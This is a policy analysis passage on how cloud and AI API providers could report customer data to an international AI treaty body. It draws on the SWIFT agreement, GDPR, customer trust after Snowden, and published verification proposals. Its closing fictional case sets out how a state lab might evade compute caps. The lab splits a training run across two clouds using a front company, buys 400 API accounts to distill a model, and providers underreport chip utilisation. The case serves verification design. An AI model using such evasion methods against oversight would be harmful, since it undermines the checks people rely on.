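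European authorities called the transfers illegal in 2006, but the United States did not need a full agreement until the data was about to leave US territory. The US government can order an AI company that processes Europeans' requests in Virginia to hand over records whatever European law says, as it could with SWIFT before 2010. European negotiators would therefore have less leverage than they had in the SWIFT negotiations.

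### How the 2010 agreement works

The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) sets out the following procedure.

1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request that specifies the categories of data it needs and explains why. The request must be as narrow as possible and must leave out the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for euro payments within Europe.
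2. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy and checks it against these conditions. Once Europol confirms that the request complies, it is legally binding in the EU as well as the United States.
3. SWIFT extracts the data, sends it to the Treasury and keeps a log.
4. The Treasury stores the data separately from other databases. Its analysts may search only for someone whom existing evidence links to terrorism, and they may not use data mining or automated profiling.
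5. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can review searches as they happen and block them.
6. The Treasury deletes data that no search has extracted within five years of receiving it. It may keep extracted data for as long as a specific investigation needs it.
7. The Treasury may share only what an individual search has found, and only as a lead in a terrorism case. To send information about an EU resident to a third country, it normally needs the consent of that person's government or an existing protocol with it.

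European police can ask the Treasury to run searches for them, which partly answers the complaint about reciprocity. Individuals can ask, through their national privacy authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights. The two sides also regularly review the whole system together.

### What the reviews found

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. In that time the Treasury sent 33 requests, averaging 136 pages, and Europol took about two days to check each one. Analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers examined all of them, queried 697 and blocked 114 (about 0.4%) because their search terms were too broad. European authorities received 58,729 leads, each a summary of one relevant transaction.

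The review team was satisfied overall. It examined 20 searches and found nothing wrong, but this is weak evidence on its own. If one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have had a 12% chance of containing no violations. The overseers' check of every search is much better evidence, although SWIFT appoints three of the full-time overseers and the Treasury can withhold some information from the visiting reviewers.

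The reviewers were more worried about how long the Treasury keeps data. Analysts look at most search results for a few seconds and never use them, but the results count as extracted data, so the five-year limit on raw data does not apply. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them. The Treasury had also copied some raw data during a change of storage and accidentally kept it past the five-year limit. It discovered the mistake in September 2020 and deleted the data a week later.

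No individual had used the right to ask about their data, so the reviewers could not tell how well the procedure worked. People are unlikely to complain about a search they don't know about, and the agreement does not entitle them to find out whether the Treasury holds their data. The lack of requests may therefore not mean that Europeans are content.

*SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* (2011), an article by the European digital rights group EDRi, describes the first inspection of Europol's checks on US requests for SWIFT data. Europol's data protection supervisors found that the requests were often too abstract and that Europol had approved every one. Europol had also relied so heavily on oral information that nobody could properly audit its decisions.

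Later inspections were more favourable. The *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017) is positive about Europol's work but repeats that the programme involves a "massive, regular, data transfer". The supervisors found this hard to reconcile with the rule that requests must be narrow. In another statement, quoted in Statewatch's *EU-USA*, they noted that Europol does not see the data or know how much SWIFT sends.

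The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took over the inspections in 2017. EDPS (2019) found that Europol managed its checks well. But the Treasury partly justified its choice of countries and message types with a yearly analysis of which data had proved useful, and Europol had never seen that analysis. No one confirmed that Europol and SWIFT were working from identical copies of a request, either.

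Someone who sees only the request can judge whether its reasons are plausible, but not whether they are true. An independent checker of this kind for an AI treaty would need to see the evidence behind each request and how much data the provider sent in response.

### What a report on an AI account could expose

Payment messages consist mainly of names, account numbers and amounts. An AI company's records about one customer can reveal much more.

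| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Identity document | Legal name, date of birth, nationality and photograph, which a thief could use to impersonate the customer |
| Network addresses and connection times | Approximate location, sometimes the employer, and travel |
| Payment data | The customer's bank, and anyone else who pays the bill |
| API requests and answers | Medical symptoms, legal disputes, political plans or unpublished work |

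A cloud provider that rents out chips normally holds only the first three kinds of record.

API requests can also expose people who have never used the service. A doctor in Warsaw might paste in a patient's notes, or a lawyer might ask for a summary of a client's divorce papers. The SWIFT agreement treats information about health, political opinions and religion as especially sensitive and its appearance in the data as exceptional, but such information would be common in requests to an AI model.

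False reports would make the privacy problem worse. The hypothetical AI company with a million foreign accounts wrongly reported 9,995 of them. If each report included 1,000 of the customer's requests to the company's AI, inspectors would receive about ten million requests made by innocent customers.

The recipient of records may also keep them longer than the company that supplied them. SWIFT kept messages for 124 days, but the Treasury can keep its copies for five years, about 15 times as long. If a treaty body kept API requests for five years, it would hold them about 60 times as long as a provider that deletes them after 30 days.

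The SWIFT safeguard that lets the Treasury search only for people it already has reason to suspect would be hard to copy. Providers discover distillation by looking for similar behaviour across thousands of accounts, which is a form of data mining. A treaty could leave that work to the provider and let inspectors search only for accounts the provider had already linked. The inspectors would then depend on the provider's detection methods but would not need a copy of everyone's traffic.

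### Misuse by providers, misuse by governments and theft

The provider already has the records, so its role in a treaty threatens privacy mainly if it keeps more of them or uses them for another purpose. If a treaty required an AI company to keep suspicious requests for two years, the company might be tempted to train its next model on them or use them to study a customer building a competing product. The Article 29 Working Party found the same problem of incompatible purposes at SWIFT. A treaty could require the company to store these records separately and use them only for inspections.

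Governments are a greater danger to some users. A national authority that forwards reports to a treaty body can read them first, and might search them for a journalist's sources. A government with staff at the treaty body might want to know which of its citizens had asked an American model how to organise a protest. The SWIFT agreement addresses this risk by allowing the Treasury to use the data only against terrorism, and by having overseers who can see every search. Putting trusted overseers in dozens of national offices, some in countries without independent courts, would be much harder.

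Thieves can steal customer data from any organisation that holds a copy. In October 2025 Discord, an online chat service, disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's customer service system and might have obtained photographs of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. The following month OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers from Mixpanel, its web analytics provider. OpenAI said no API requests or identity documents were taken. Both breaches happened at contractors, and a treaty channel would add at least two more organisations that hold customer data.

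In *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, Arlazarov (2026) favours systems that limit how much identity data other companies receive or store. A treaty report rarely needs a passport photograph. The provider could instead report that it had checked a passport, the date of the check and the issuing country. Matching customer lists without revealing the names could further reduce the privacy risk.

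### The law a European user could invoke

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in 2018 replaced the directive that SWIFT had broken. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies. A report that a company in Paris rented 30,000 chips would therefore raise few GDPR problems unless it named the director or the owners.

Suppose an American AI company reported a French programmer's account to the US Commerce Department because an American rule required it. She could complain to the French privacy authority or go to court, and she would probably rely first on Article 48 of the GDPR. Under that article, a foreign court's or authority's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Article 29 Working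 Party, quotes the article in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025).

Article 48 does not forbid every disclosure. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that a foreign request does not in itself justify processing or transferring the data, but that a company may have other legal grounds for doing so. The article also cannot stop an American court from fining a company that refuses. It mentions only orders from other countries, so it might not cover a demand that came directly from a treaty body. The GDPR's general transfer rules would still apply, because they cover international organisations as well as foreign countries.

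She could also rely on *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook. The court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to American companies, as it had struck down an earlier one, Safe Harbor, in 2015. Both times it objected to potential bulk surveillance by the US government, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers*. In 2020 it also found that Europeans had no effective way to challenge that surveillance in the United States.

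The programmer could argue that a duty to report thousands of mostly innocent accounts is another form of bulk access. Commerce could answer that the reports are targeted, because they cover only customers who meet published criteria. That answer would be fairly convincing for rentals of 30,000 chips, but much less so for API accounts that an unreliable detector flagged.

The current arrangement is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023. By then the United States had issued new limits on surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court upheld it on 3 September 2025. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the judges relied partly on the Data Protection Review Court's power to review surveillance after the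 fact.

Latombe appealed the General Court's decision to the higher Court of Justice (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). That court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026, so the framework remains in force. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. The Commission can suspend or repeal its approval if necessary (IAPP, *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*).

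The framework covers only the transfer of Europeans' data to participating companies in the United States. It does not authorise anyone to send that data on to a treaty body. If the Court of Justice struck it down, though, AI companies would need another legal basis for much of their ordinary European business. Joe Jones of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Euronews (*EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US*, 2025) that a disruption would probably hurt more now than in 2015 or 2020, partly because of AI.

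### Commerce's answer on privacy

The Commerce Department had faced these questions while preparing its 2024 proposal for cloud companies. In 2021 it asked how customer checks would affect data protection, citing the GDPR and California's privacy law. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the replies, some commenters wanted customers' data to be processed consistently with both laws. Others asked Commerce not to disrupt ongoing negotiations on transatlantic data. But many wanted the rule to help US police obtain data on domain name owners, which had become harder to get since the GDPR took effect.

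Commerce answered them all in one sentence. It said it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information requested or because "the need for data collection falls into relevant exemptions". It did not say which information was unprotected or which exemptions it meant.

The answer is unconvincing when applied to Europeans. An individual customer's name, home address and card number are personal data under the GDPR, and network addresses often are too. The GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member state law, so an American regulation would not count. A provider could probably justify checking identities to prevent fraud. It would have more trouble justifying a report to Commerce, as Voci's warning about conflict with foreign privacy law suggests.

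### What a treaty could provide, and what it would still have to satisfy

According to the EDPB, an international agreement can supply both a reason to process the data and a ground for transferring it. The 2010 agreement, for example, authorises and requires SWIFT to send the data once Europol approves a request, and then treats SWIFT as having complied with EU law on transfers. It also treats the Treasury's data protection as adequate for as long as the Treasury keeps its commitments. If the EU joined an AI treaty, similar clauses could protect AI companies that reported to a verification body.

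The SWIFT agreement's preamble states that it sets no precedent, so negotiators who copied its wording could not claim that the EU had already accepted the principle. They would also need the European Parliament's consent, and the vote of February 2010 suggests that they should involve its members before signing.

Even a ratified treaty must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2017 the Court of Justice found that the EU could not conclude a planned agreement to give Canada airline passenger data, because parts of it were incompatible with the Charter. One objection was that Canada would have kept data on all passengers after they left the country, even without evidence that they were dangerous. A treaty body would probably face the same objection if it kept a customer's file for five years after clearing them of any violation. That objection would limit how far inspectors could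 search old reports.

Giving users a remedy may be hardest. Under the SWIFT agreement, a European can in principle take a complaint to an American court. But international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so users might have nowhere to sue if a treaty body misused their records. The treaty would probably have to create an independent tribunal that could see a user's file, order its deletion and award compensation.

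The easiest way to meet all these demands is to report less. A declaration that a company rented 30,000 chips for 90 days would need to contain almost no personal data, and the EU could probably accept it with modest safeguards. For API accounts, the EU would be much more likely to agree if users' requests stayed with the provider unless inspectors could show an independent checker a specific reason to see them.

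## Foreign customers' trust in US providers after 2013 and in 2026

European law gives foreign users several ways to object to a report, but unhappy customers can also switch providers. The best-known test of whether they would began in June 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from American internet companies. Foreign customers learned that their providers had to comply with demands from US intelligence, and analysts tried to estimate how many would leave.

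### The forecasts of lost revenue

The most cited forecast is *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Castro estimated that US providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. He started from the $113.9 billion he expected customers outside the United States to spend on cloud services in 2016, and varied the share going to US providers.

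| Case for 2016 | US share of the foreign market | US revenue from it | Loss that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosures | 75% | $85.4 billion | None |
| Low estimate | 65% | $74.0 billion | $11.4 billion |
| High estimate | 55% | $62.6 billion | $22.8 billion |

Castro based these shares on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ran within weeks of the first stories. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they would be less likely to use one. Castro admitted that the data were thin. A company that cancelled one project may have kept others, and respondents who said they would be less likely to use an American provider may still have renewed their contracts.

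The market research firm Forrester put the possible loss as high as $180 billion, a quarter of IT service providers' revenue, in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*. In 2015, Forrester's *PRISM’s Business Impact* lowered the three-year figure to $47 billion for cloud and outsourcing together. Forrester put the loss for cloud services and platforms alone at just over $500 million, according to Henderson (2015), in *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad*. ITIF's low estimate was more than 40 times as large, although the two organisations may have defined the cloud differently.

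ITIF, by contrast, said in June 2015 that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but it gave no new total, Fortune (2015) reported.

Forrester based its revision on a survey of companies' behaviour a year after the disclosures. It asked 1,668 IT decision-makers outside the United States whether their company had stopped or reduced spending on American internet services because of security concerns. According to SmartData Collective's *Forrester Releases Report on Impact of Snowden Revelations*, 26% said yes, and about a third of those, or 9% of everyone asked, gave fear of spying as the main reason. Others wanted to support companies at home or had to follow rules against storing data abroad.

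Some American companies lost business. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* mentions that the web host Servint reportedly lost more than half of its overseas clients and that the German government decided to end a contract with Verizon. But customers most often stayed and took precautions. More than 90% of the people Forrester surveyed said the leak had led to more use of encryption.

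Encryption would hide little from a treaty inspector looking for large rentals, because it does not affect the provider's billing records. It would hide even less on a model API, because the provider's model normally has to process the request in readable form.

### Market share and the missing comparison

US providers went on to dominate the European cloud market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) estimates that European companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70%. European providers' sales more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the whole market grew sixfold, to €61 billion.

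This is the opposite of a lasting move away from American companies, but the figures start in 2017 and so miss the years when Snowden's disclosures should have hurt those companies most. The figures also cannot show what would have happened without the disclosures. Castro counted sales that US providers would fail to win as "losses", and even his high estimate of those losses had their foreign revenue rising slightly, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016, so rising sales were consistent with his forecast.

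Non-European providers could have lost substantial revenue to distrust even though their share of the European market rose a great deal between 2017 and 2024. If distrust reduced their share by three percentage points in 2024, they lost about €1.8 billion that year. Synergy attributes their success to scale, with US companies investing about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. A customer in Lyon might have trusted Amazon less than in 2012 and still found no other provider that could meet its needs.

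The same problem affects more recent figures. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), a German article, points out that American suppliers report record results but publish few usable figures for Europe, so the AI boom could be hiding a shift there. A better test would compare similar customers with different exposure to US surveillance. Forrester's survey is a poor substitute because it relies on respondents' own accounts of why they cut spending, but it is still better evidence of motives than market share is.

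### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Foreign customers got a different reason to worry on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required a licence for any export of the models, including access by any foreign person anywhere. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. It made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

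Restricting use by nationality was too difficult, so Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). Customers who used the models through another company also lost access. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Anthropic's other models kept working. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

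The practical damage was probably modest, because Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier and few businesses could have come to depend on them. The precedent matters more. *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, argues that the order turned a theoretical supply risk for business customers into a concrete one. The risk was harder to judge because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

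The episode also gives foreign customers a reason to dislike identity checks. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. With reliable nationality records in June, Anthropic could have cut off only foreigners and kept serving Americans. A German manufacturer asked for its ownership chart might reasonably wonder whether the information will later be used to cut off its access.

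In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry. Foreign governments' responses are harder to establish. The clearest link to later purchasing comes from T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT arm, which sells an alternative to American clouds. Its chief sovereignty officer, Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic, named export limits on some AI models among the worries of European companies and governments, according to *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. She also mentioned the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services. T-Systems gains when buyers share these worries.

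Anthropic's business does not seem to have suffered much. In the quarter after the withdrawal, it entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The ranking is worldwide and the market had grown 55% in a year, so some foreign customers may have left without it showing in the ranking, but a mass departure is very unlikely.

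### What Europeans are buying

European governments have started to buy "sovereign" cloud services, which can keep running under European control. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to groups led by companies from Luxembourg, Belgium, Germany and France. The Dutch government signed an agreement with one of them, StackIT. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and German public broadcasters have included similar requirements in their purchases, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026).

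The April contracts came before the June withdrawal, so the withdrawal cannot have caused them. The contracts are also small, worth at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of what Europe spent on cloud services in 2024.

Suppliers report much faster change. T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, and Nextcloud, a German software company, says demand has risen fivefold since President Trump's second term began (Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026)). Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the starting level or how many enquiries became contracts. The same article cites a draft European Commission text from June, according to which the three largest American companies still hold more than 70% of the market.

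Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast in February that European spending on sovereign IaaS would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026 and $23.1 billion in 2027. That would be growth of more than 80% a year, faster than the world cloud market. Gartner expected 80% of worldwide spending on sovereign IaaS to come from new projects or from old systems not yet in the cloud. Most of the money would therefore come from customers choosing local providers for work new to the cloud, while leaving their existing cloud work where it is.

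A sovereign service may still use American technology. S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French company Thales, is part of the Commission's €180 million programme. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that EU plans for sovereign clouds still allow for US companies. EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign policy research institute, describes a stricter idea raised during work on an EU certificate for cloud security. The certificate's highest level would have required providers to have European headquarters and majority European owners, because keeping data in Europe does not by itself keep it from foreign intelligence services.

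These buyers seem to fear losing their service at least as much as being watched. Markus Noga, chief technology officer of the German provider IONOS, said the real value is that customers need not worry about somebody switching the service off. A duty to report large rentals does not create the power to do that. A treaty could also forbid governments to use the reports for export controls, though customers who remember June 2026 may not believe that promise.

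### Models that customers run themselves

A customer who wants to avoid American AI companies can also download a model with public weights, and many of the strongest are Chinese. Two House committees reported in November that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use these Chinese models. They probably chose them for lower prices or more control over the model, not out of fear of a foreign government's records, since the American providers they passed over answer to their own government. Their use still shows that established businesses find these models good enough for at least some work.

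Using a downloaded model leaves no record with any AI company. If the user rents the machines, a cloud provider has a record of the rental, but running a model for one company may take far fewer chips than any sensible treaty threshold. This is mostly harmless for a treaty that limits only training, because using a finished model is not training. It matters much more if the treaty also limits distillation.

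Europe offers less of an alternative to US providers in AI models than in cloud services. Ströbele Romero reports that the European Commission is now concentrating on industrial uses of AI instead of developing highly capable European models. A European company that wants a near-frontier model therefore has to choose mainly between American services and Chinese models it can download.

### The argument that reporting defeats itself

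In its comments on the 2024 proposal, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that invasive checks would discourage customers, encourage them to give false information or drive them to providers outside the United States. Those providers could charge less because they would not have to rebuild their sign-up systems. Business customers would have the strongest incentive to move, because they would have to disclose who owns them and keep that information up to date. People living under repressive governments might give up services that protect them.

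The coalition added that customers might move to companies more exposed to hackers or to foreign governments, and that malicious users could go to uncooperative providers abroad. It offered no sales data or customer survey to support the prediction. The presidential advisory committee it cited had also warned of friction with allies whose help the United States needs against hackers.

Applied to a treaty, this becomes an argument that reporting drives away the customers it is meant to catch. Customers know which providers report, and those with something to hide have the most to gain from leaving. They leave first, and the provider keeps filing reports about people who have done nothing wrong.

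Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers and 10 of them are breaking the treaty. When reporting begins, about 20 of the honest customers (2%) and 8 of the violators leave. The provider has lost under 3% of its customers, which it might not notice in a growing market, but its reports now cover only 2 of the 10 violators.

The evidence from 2013 suggests that most ordinary customers stay, which is good for providers' revenue. But it provides almost no information about the few customers an inspector cares about, because they would not have told Forrester why they moved.

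The distillation campaigns are more relevant, because those customers did have something to hide. Laboratories that Anthropic had banned kept coming back in disguise because they wanted Claude's answers, which they could not get elsewhere. But according to Anthropic, Zhipu moved to easier targets when Fable's cyber skills proved too hard to copy. So customers of this kind will hide to keep using a service that is hard to replace, but will leave if an alternative is good enough.

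How easily a laboratory could replace a cloud provider depends on its size. Ten chips are easy to rent from another company, but a laboratory that needs 33,000 for three months has far fewer choices. European providers remain a fraction of the size of their US rivals, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026). For a Chinese laboratory, the November 2026 rule also covers American chips in foreign data centres. A government may prefer to build its own data centre, but that is slower than renting and easier to see from a satellite. The self-defeat argument is therefore strongest for small rentals and for work that a downloadable model can do, and weakest for frontier training runs.

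### If every treaty state had the same duty

A treaty could remove part of customers' reason to leave US providers by binding providers in all its member states and sending the reports to a neutral body. If a French provider had to file the same declaration as Amazon, a customer could not avoid the declaration by switching to it, and Amazon would no longer bear a cost that its French competitor avoids. This would address most of the coalition's complaint about competition.

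Castro proposed something similar in 2013, on a smaller scale. He wanted international rules, perhaps as part of trade agreements, requiring transparency about what American and foreign companies disclose to governments. He pointed out that German law also let intelligence officials monitor telecommunications without a court order, so customers who left US providers might not escape surveillance. A common duty would make such comparisons easier because everyone could read the same rule.

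The reply depends on which countries join. If one country with plenty of chips stayed out, it could advertise that it doesn't report customers to the people inspectors were looking for. Members could respond by restricting trade with non-members, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some chemicals. For example, they could refuse to supply chips to non-members' data centres. Such restrictions would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

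A neutral recipient would help only with customers who object to Washington receiving their records. Those customers would gain little if the reports passed through a US national authority first. Even if the reports went directly to the neutral recipient, an American provider would still have to obey a US subpoena for the same records, and the Commerce Department could still order it to cut off foreign customers.

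## Three ways an AI provider could report to a treaty body

Researchers have published several designs for checking compliance with an AI treaty. Most are mainly about chips and data centres, with little on the customers who rent computing power or use a model API.

### What the published proposals require of providers

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Any cluster more powerful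 than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would give the treaty body a register of these chips and update it every 90 days.

For a cloud company, this would mean continuous monitoring of its chips and possibly a duty to declare the jobs it runs on them. The treaty body could rerun a job to check the declaration. But no article requires cloud or API companies to identify or report their customers. Scher and colleagues mention that members could bar non-members from renting chips or using APIs. Such a ban would need a KYC rule, because a company couldn't enforce it without knowing who its customers were.

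The omission makes sense because the draft requires each government to prevent forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction. If a foreign laboratory broke the training limit using rented chips in Finland, Finland would be responsible. Inspectors who can see what every chip is doing also have less need to know who is paying for it. Scher and colleagues worried less about the use of existing models than about the training of new ones, but they were judging the models of August 2025 and expected monitoring to become harder as models improved.

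MIRI's earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argues that physical inspections can often substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready. But inspectors who suspected that two customers were really one would still need customer records to investigate.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. None uses the customer records of cloud or API companies. The closest are inspections in which officials read activity logs kept by the chips, and a duty on banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. If a laboratory rents its chips, its bank has no hardware purchase to flag. The paper leaves detecting forbidden uses of finished models to future research.

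Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Customer records are not one of the six layers. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. Customer records could be available sooner, because providers already hold many of them.

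Heim and colleagues propose a much larger role for cloud companies, which would keep records, verify customers and their activities, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The companies would hold some records until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, but might have to report very large training runs without being asked. The proposal uses the United States as its main example and leaves the legal details of an international system to others. It does not cover ready-made model services, though Heim and colleagues thought the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services.

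*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing the total computing that a cloud company supplies to each customer, using allocation logs, bills and usage data. The audits are meant for US export controls, but a treaty would need the same figures. The audits would probably require providers to share information with each other, because customers can split their work among several companies.

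*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists billing records and KYC rules among the tools for monitoring a treaty, and identifies the same weakness. It also calls Executive Order 14110 a "functional precedent" for KYC in computing. That is an overstatement, because Commerce only proposed the rule and Trump revoked the order.

### A laboratory with two clouds and an API

These proposals and the older reporting systems suggest three ways for customer records to reach a treaty body. Providers could declare all use above a threshold, report only suspicious customers through a national authority, or keep the records and answer inspectors' questions. No government has tried any of these for an AI treaty, so we can only infer their strengths and weaknesses. A fictional case makes them easier to compare.

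Suppose that a country called Veria has joined a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. The treaty also obliges members to stop their laboratories from copying foreign models without permission. Veria's state laboratory, Larch, breaks both rules:

- It rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, in its own name, from Norcloud. This company is in Norland, a treaty member and a rival of Veria.
- A front company, Pine Analytics, rents another 20,000 chips for the same 90 days from Sudcloud. This company is in Sudria, a treaty member and an ally of Veria. The two clusters train one model together.
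- Larch also buys 400 accounts from a reseller and uses them to collect 12 million answers from a model that Quill, an AI company in Norland, sells through an API.

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, each rental comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Each is below the cap, but together they total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceed it.

The table shows what each design might require. The thresholds are illustrative.

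| | Routine declarations | Suspicion reports | Inspectors' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a cloud provider | Customer, ultimate parent, chips, dates, operations and data traffic with other sites, for all use above 10²⁵ operations a quarter | The same facts, plus what looked wrong, for suspicious customers only | Whether it served a named customer, and the size and dates of any rental |
| From an API provider | Customer, parent, model and number of requests, for any linked group of accounts above 5 million requests a quarter | The accounts, the links between them, and the number and general subject of requests | Whether its records contain a given name, payment detail or network address |
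| Route | Provider to national authority to treaty body, every quarter | Provider to national authority, which decides what to forward | Treaty body to provider and back, directly or through the national authority |

### Declaring every large customer

Routine declarations would cover both rentals, whether or not anybody found them odd. The threshold equals about 3,200 chips running for the whole quarter, so Larch would need at least 13 separate rentals to keep each one below it. Heim and colleagues think finding more than ten providers with enough capacity would be very difficult. Larch might instead use 13 front companies at a few providers, but each provider could see its own machines working together.

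The inspectors would receive the names of two apparently unrelated customers, each below the cap, but data traffic could show them a link. Clusters that train one model have to keep exchanging data, and Heim and colleagues note that providers measure the data entering and leaving a cluster. If Norcloud declared a heavy flow to Sudcloud's site and Sudcloud declared a matching one, inspectors would have good reason to add the rentals together.

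Larch can lie about its name much more easily than about how many chips it rents. According to Heim and colleagues, customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data. The provider could alter it, though, and the easiest figure to adjust is the share of peak speed that the chips reached. If both companies reported 30% instead of 40%, the reported total would fall to about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the cap. Inspectors who arrived three months later could still count the chips, but they could not measure what share of peak speed the chips had reached. Power records would give only a rough estimate, because power use does not rise in proportion to computing.

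Declarations should therefore list the number of chips and hours separately, so that inspectors can calculate the maximum number of operations. For each of Larch's rentals, the maximum is about 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the cap and would justify a question from inspectors. The same test would flag any honest customer that rented more than about 12,900 chips for 90 days, but there should be few such customers.

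A provider could also leave a customer out altogether. A chip register like the one Scher and colleagues propose would make this harder, because the declared rentals have to fit the provider's total capacity. Suppose Norcloud has 200,000 chips and declares 150,000 as rented to large customers. The other 50,000 might serve thousands of small businesses, or 20,000 of them might serve Larch, so inspectors would also have to examine a sample of the undeclared use.

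Declarations work less well for the API. Quill would report the 400 accounts only if it realised they belonged together. If it sorted them into four groups of 100, each group would have sent 3 million requests and Quill would have nothing to declare. Even a complete declaration would list the accounts under their false names, alongside honest customers such as a large retailer running a chatbot. Inspectors would also have very little to check the declaration against. A false cloud declaration has to fit the number of chips in a building, but Quill could invent or hide a group of accounts with hardly any effect on what an inspector could measure.

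### Reporting only suspicious customers

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Egan and Heim similarly wanted reports only on customers who fit a high-risk profile. In Larch's case, such a system would probably expose the copying but miss the training run.

This is because Quill loses business when somebody copies its model, so it has an incentive to look for the accounts and report them, while Norcloud makes money from Larch. At a guessed price of $2 an hour for each chip, the rental is worth about $86 million. Larch has given its real name and its half of the run is legal on its own, so Norcloud would find little to suspect even if it looked. Pine should attract more attention because it is a new company with no products and an $86 million computing bill, but Sudcloud would be reporting one of its best customers.

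The national authorities would decide what to forward. Norland would probably send Quill's report straight away, since it embarrasses a rival. Sudria might hold Sudcloud's report about Pine for further study. The treaty body would then have an accusation of copying, sent by Veria's rival, but no information about the training run. It could not tell whether Sudria had received no reports or had suppressed one.

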